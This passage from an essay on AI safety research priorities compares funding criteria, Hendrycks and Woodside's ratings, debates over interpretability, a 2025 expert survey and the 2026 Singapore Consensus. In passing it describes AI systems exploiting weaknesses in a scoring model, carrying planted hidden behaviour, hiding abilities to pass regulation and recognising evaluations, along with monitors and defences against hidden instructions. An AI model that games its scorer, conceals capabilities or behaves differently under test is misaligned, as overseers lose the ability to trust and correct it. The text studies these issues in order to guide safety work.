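Finally, the example assumes that a firm seeks only profit. The people who run AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe too, and some of them took up the work because they were worried about one. They may spend more on prevention than shareholders would like, although a competitor that spends less can then develop AI faster.

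### Hendrycks and Woodside's ratings

In 2022, in the fifth post of their *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside used criteria closer to the funders' three. They rated each area from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and considered only problems that researchers could study by experiment.

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
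|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden behaviour planted in models | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding unnecessary power | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Two years after Critch gave interpretability a 6 for neglect, Hendrycks and Woodside gave transparency their lowest neglect rating. They judged neglect by money and people, and pointed to a large research community with many funders, including DARPA, which had provided tens of millions of dollars. They agreed with Critch that progress was inadequate, but treated this as low tractability rather than neglect. A donor would draw opposite conclusions from the two accounts, because inadequate progress is a reason to fund work that nobody has tried, but a reason not to fund work that many have tried and failed at.

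They complained that transparency researchers had missed their own goals, such as finding behaviour that someone else had planted in a model. In 2025, Marks and his colleagues ran audits that achieved something like this, although the auditors could also search the training data. The low tractability of transparency research in 2022 was therefore not permanent.

They cared about adversarial robustness mostly because of a risk in how AI systems may be trained, and much less because of altered pictures. Developers may train one system to score how well an outcome matches human values and another to get the highest score it can. If the scoring system has weaknesses, the second system will find and exploit them, and end up pursuing something nobody wanted. A robust scoring system would reduce this risk.

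Although many people worked on adversarial robustness, Hendrycks and Woodside thought some parts of it were neglected. University researchers lacked the computing power to study large systems, and few studied attacks that defenders had not anticipated. Anomaly detection, their name for out-of-distribution detection, was a smaller field. Its most cited paper had little more than 1,000 citations, compared with over 10,000 for one paper on adversarial robustness. They wanted detectors that would warn people early enough to stop AI systems that were going out of control.

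They also applied the rule that a research area expected to grow large should add as little as possible to AI's general capabilities. Adversarial robustness for images met this rule easily, because training against attacks usually made models less accurate. Anomaly detection mostly met it, because researchers typically looked for better warning signals in a finished model without changing the model. Hendrycks later helped turn the same concern into measurements in *Safetywashing*.

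Hendrycks and Woodside said that transparency research was having no effect on capabilities research because its insights had not helped anyone improve a model. H3, from the same year, is a counterexample, since its designers drew on work about induction heads.

The rule also doesn't address Critch's main objection to robustness research. A method can let a company release a model sooner without making the model more intelligent, as Anthropic's classifiers may have done for Claude Opus 4. A funder who follows the rule would therefore support work that Critch might consider unhelpful.

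### Whether interpretability needs more people

By 2023 some safety researchers thought interpretability was attracting too many people. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* reviewed the ways the field was supposed to reduce risk and rejected most of them. Segerie thought auditing a model for deception by looking inside it was out of reach, and measures to prevent deception were more workable. He also argued that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work, and that the research might do harm by speeding up progress in AI capabilities.

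Segerie's doubts about ambitious goals have held up fairly well. Two years later, DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. But his conclusion does not follow if incomplete methods are useful. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that such methods can be, since the tests revealed a problem that was barely visible in the model's written output. The accountability Critch hopes for may not require a complete account of a model either, since a regulator could use one reliable warning sign.

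Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, took almost the opposite view in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described a race between understanding models and making them more powerful, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. He urged other companies to put more resources into the field and said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

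In his essay, Amodei argued that interpretability had commercial value but that companies were still doing too little of it, which casts some doubt on the claim that a commercially useful field cannot be neglected. His view fits the incentive argument, under which companies invest too little when the largest benefits go to the public. But his company was a leader in the field he was promoting, so his opinion is not independent evidence. Segerie and Amodei could both be right if interpretability had plenty of newcomers but too few resources for the difficult work on the largest models.

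### The expert survey of 2025

A survey should depend less on one person's opinion. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied, about half of them academics. Respondents chose the categories they knew, then rated areas within them from 1 to 5.

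Respondents judged an area's importance by whether solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. They judged its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25 and ranked the 76 areas that had enough answers.

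| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 12 | How language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
| 40 | Explainability | 4.00 | 3.43 | 13.71 |
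| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| 60 | Analysing features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 65 | Adversarial robustness to small changes | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 |

The respondents apparently cared more about finding out whether interpretability works than about further analysis of features and circuits. They ranked research on small changes to inputs, already the subject of thousands of papers, near the bottom. Both results fit the experiments, in which simple probes often outperformed sparse autoencoders and robustness to artificial changes seldom carried over to natural ones.

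The survey did not ask about neglectedness, so an area could rank first because it was important and easy to advance, even if it already had more money than it could spend. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that evaluations of dangerous capabilities were still "undercapitalized relative to" their importance, but this is mostly their own interpretation. Of the 31 respondents who favoured this work, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people.

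The ranking is also very uncertain. Only three people rated the importance of the area in first place, compared with eight for validating interpretability methods and seven for analysing features and circuits. Those seven disagreed so much that their average has a standard error of about 0.65 points. If the last two groups are treated as separate, the gap of 0.95 between their averages could easily be due to chance. Features and circuits had the second-highest variance in the survey, while validating interpretability methods was among the areas with the strongest consensus.

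Most of the people sampled had published papers in one of the areas, and they may favour their own subject. The low scores for features and circuits are therefore more striking, because the people rating that category had chosen it as one they knew. Their answers were anonymous, so we can't tell whether they worked on it themselves.

The definitions also matter, because a $10 billion loss is a thousandth of the disaster in the invented example, and many companies would have strong reasons to prevent it. Work that helps only with much larger disasters gets no extra credit. The two-year limit also counts against slow research, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that understanding models deeply will probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

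They give one specific reason to expect companies to underinvest. Developers may do too little to find a model's hidden abilities because a model that appears less capable can meet regulatory standards more easily. Finding these abilities could lose a company money, so its incentive not to look goes beyond indifference to harm. Research on finding hidden abilities ranked sixth and drew the most responses.

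### Priorities in 2026

The Singapore document is a newer statement of expert opinion, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It is a consensus text rather than a survey, and was revised until a diverse group could broadly agree on it. It shows which problems few participants would dismiss, but not how strongly they favoured one over another or which they thought were underfunded.

Its priorities differ from those of 2016. On loss of control, it prioritises evaluations that still work when a model can recognise them, ways to verify the AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable. For agents, it prioritises defences against hidden instructions and tests closer to real use. These are robustness and interpretability problems in the broad sense, though researchers who studied pneumonia classifiers or saliency maps might not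 see them as the same subject.

Commercial demand has not yet made AI agents reliable. Companies have strong reasons to want dependable agents, but ten years after Karnofsky's post, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes agents' unreliability as a barrier to adoption. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Where a company already has the tools, as OpenAI did with its monitors before the Hugging Face attack, a grant for more research may improve safety less than a rule requiring the company to use them.
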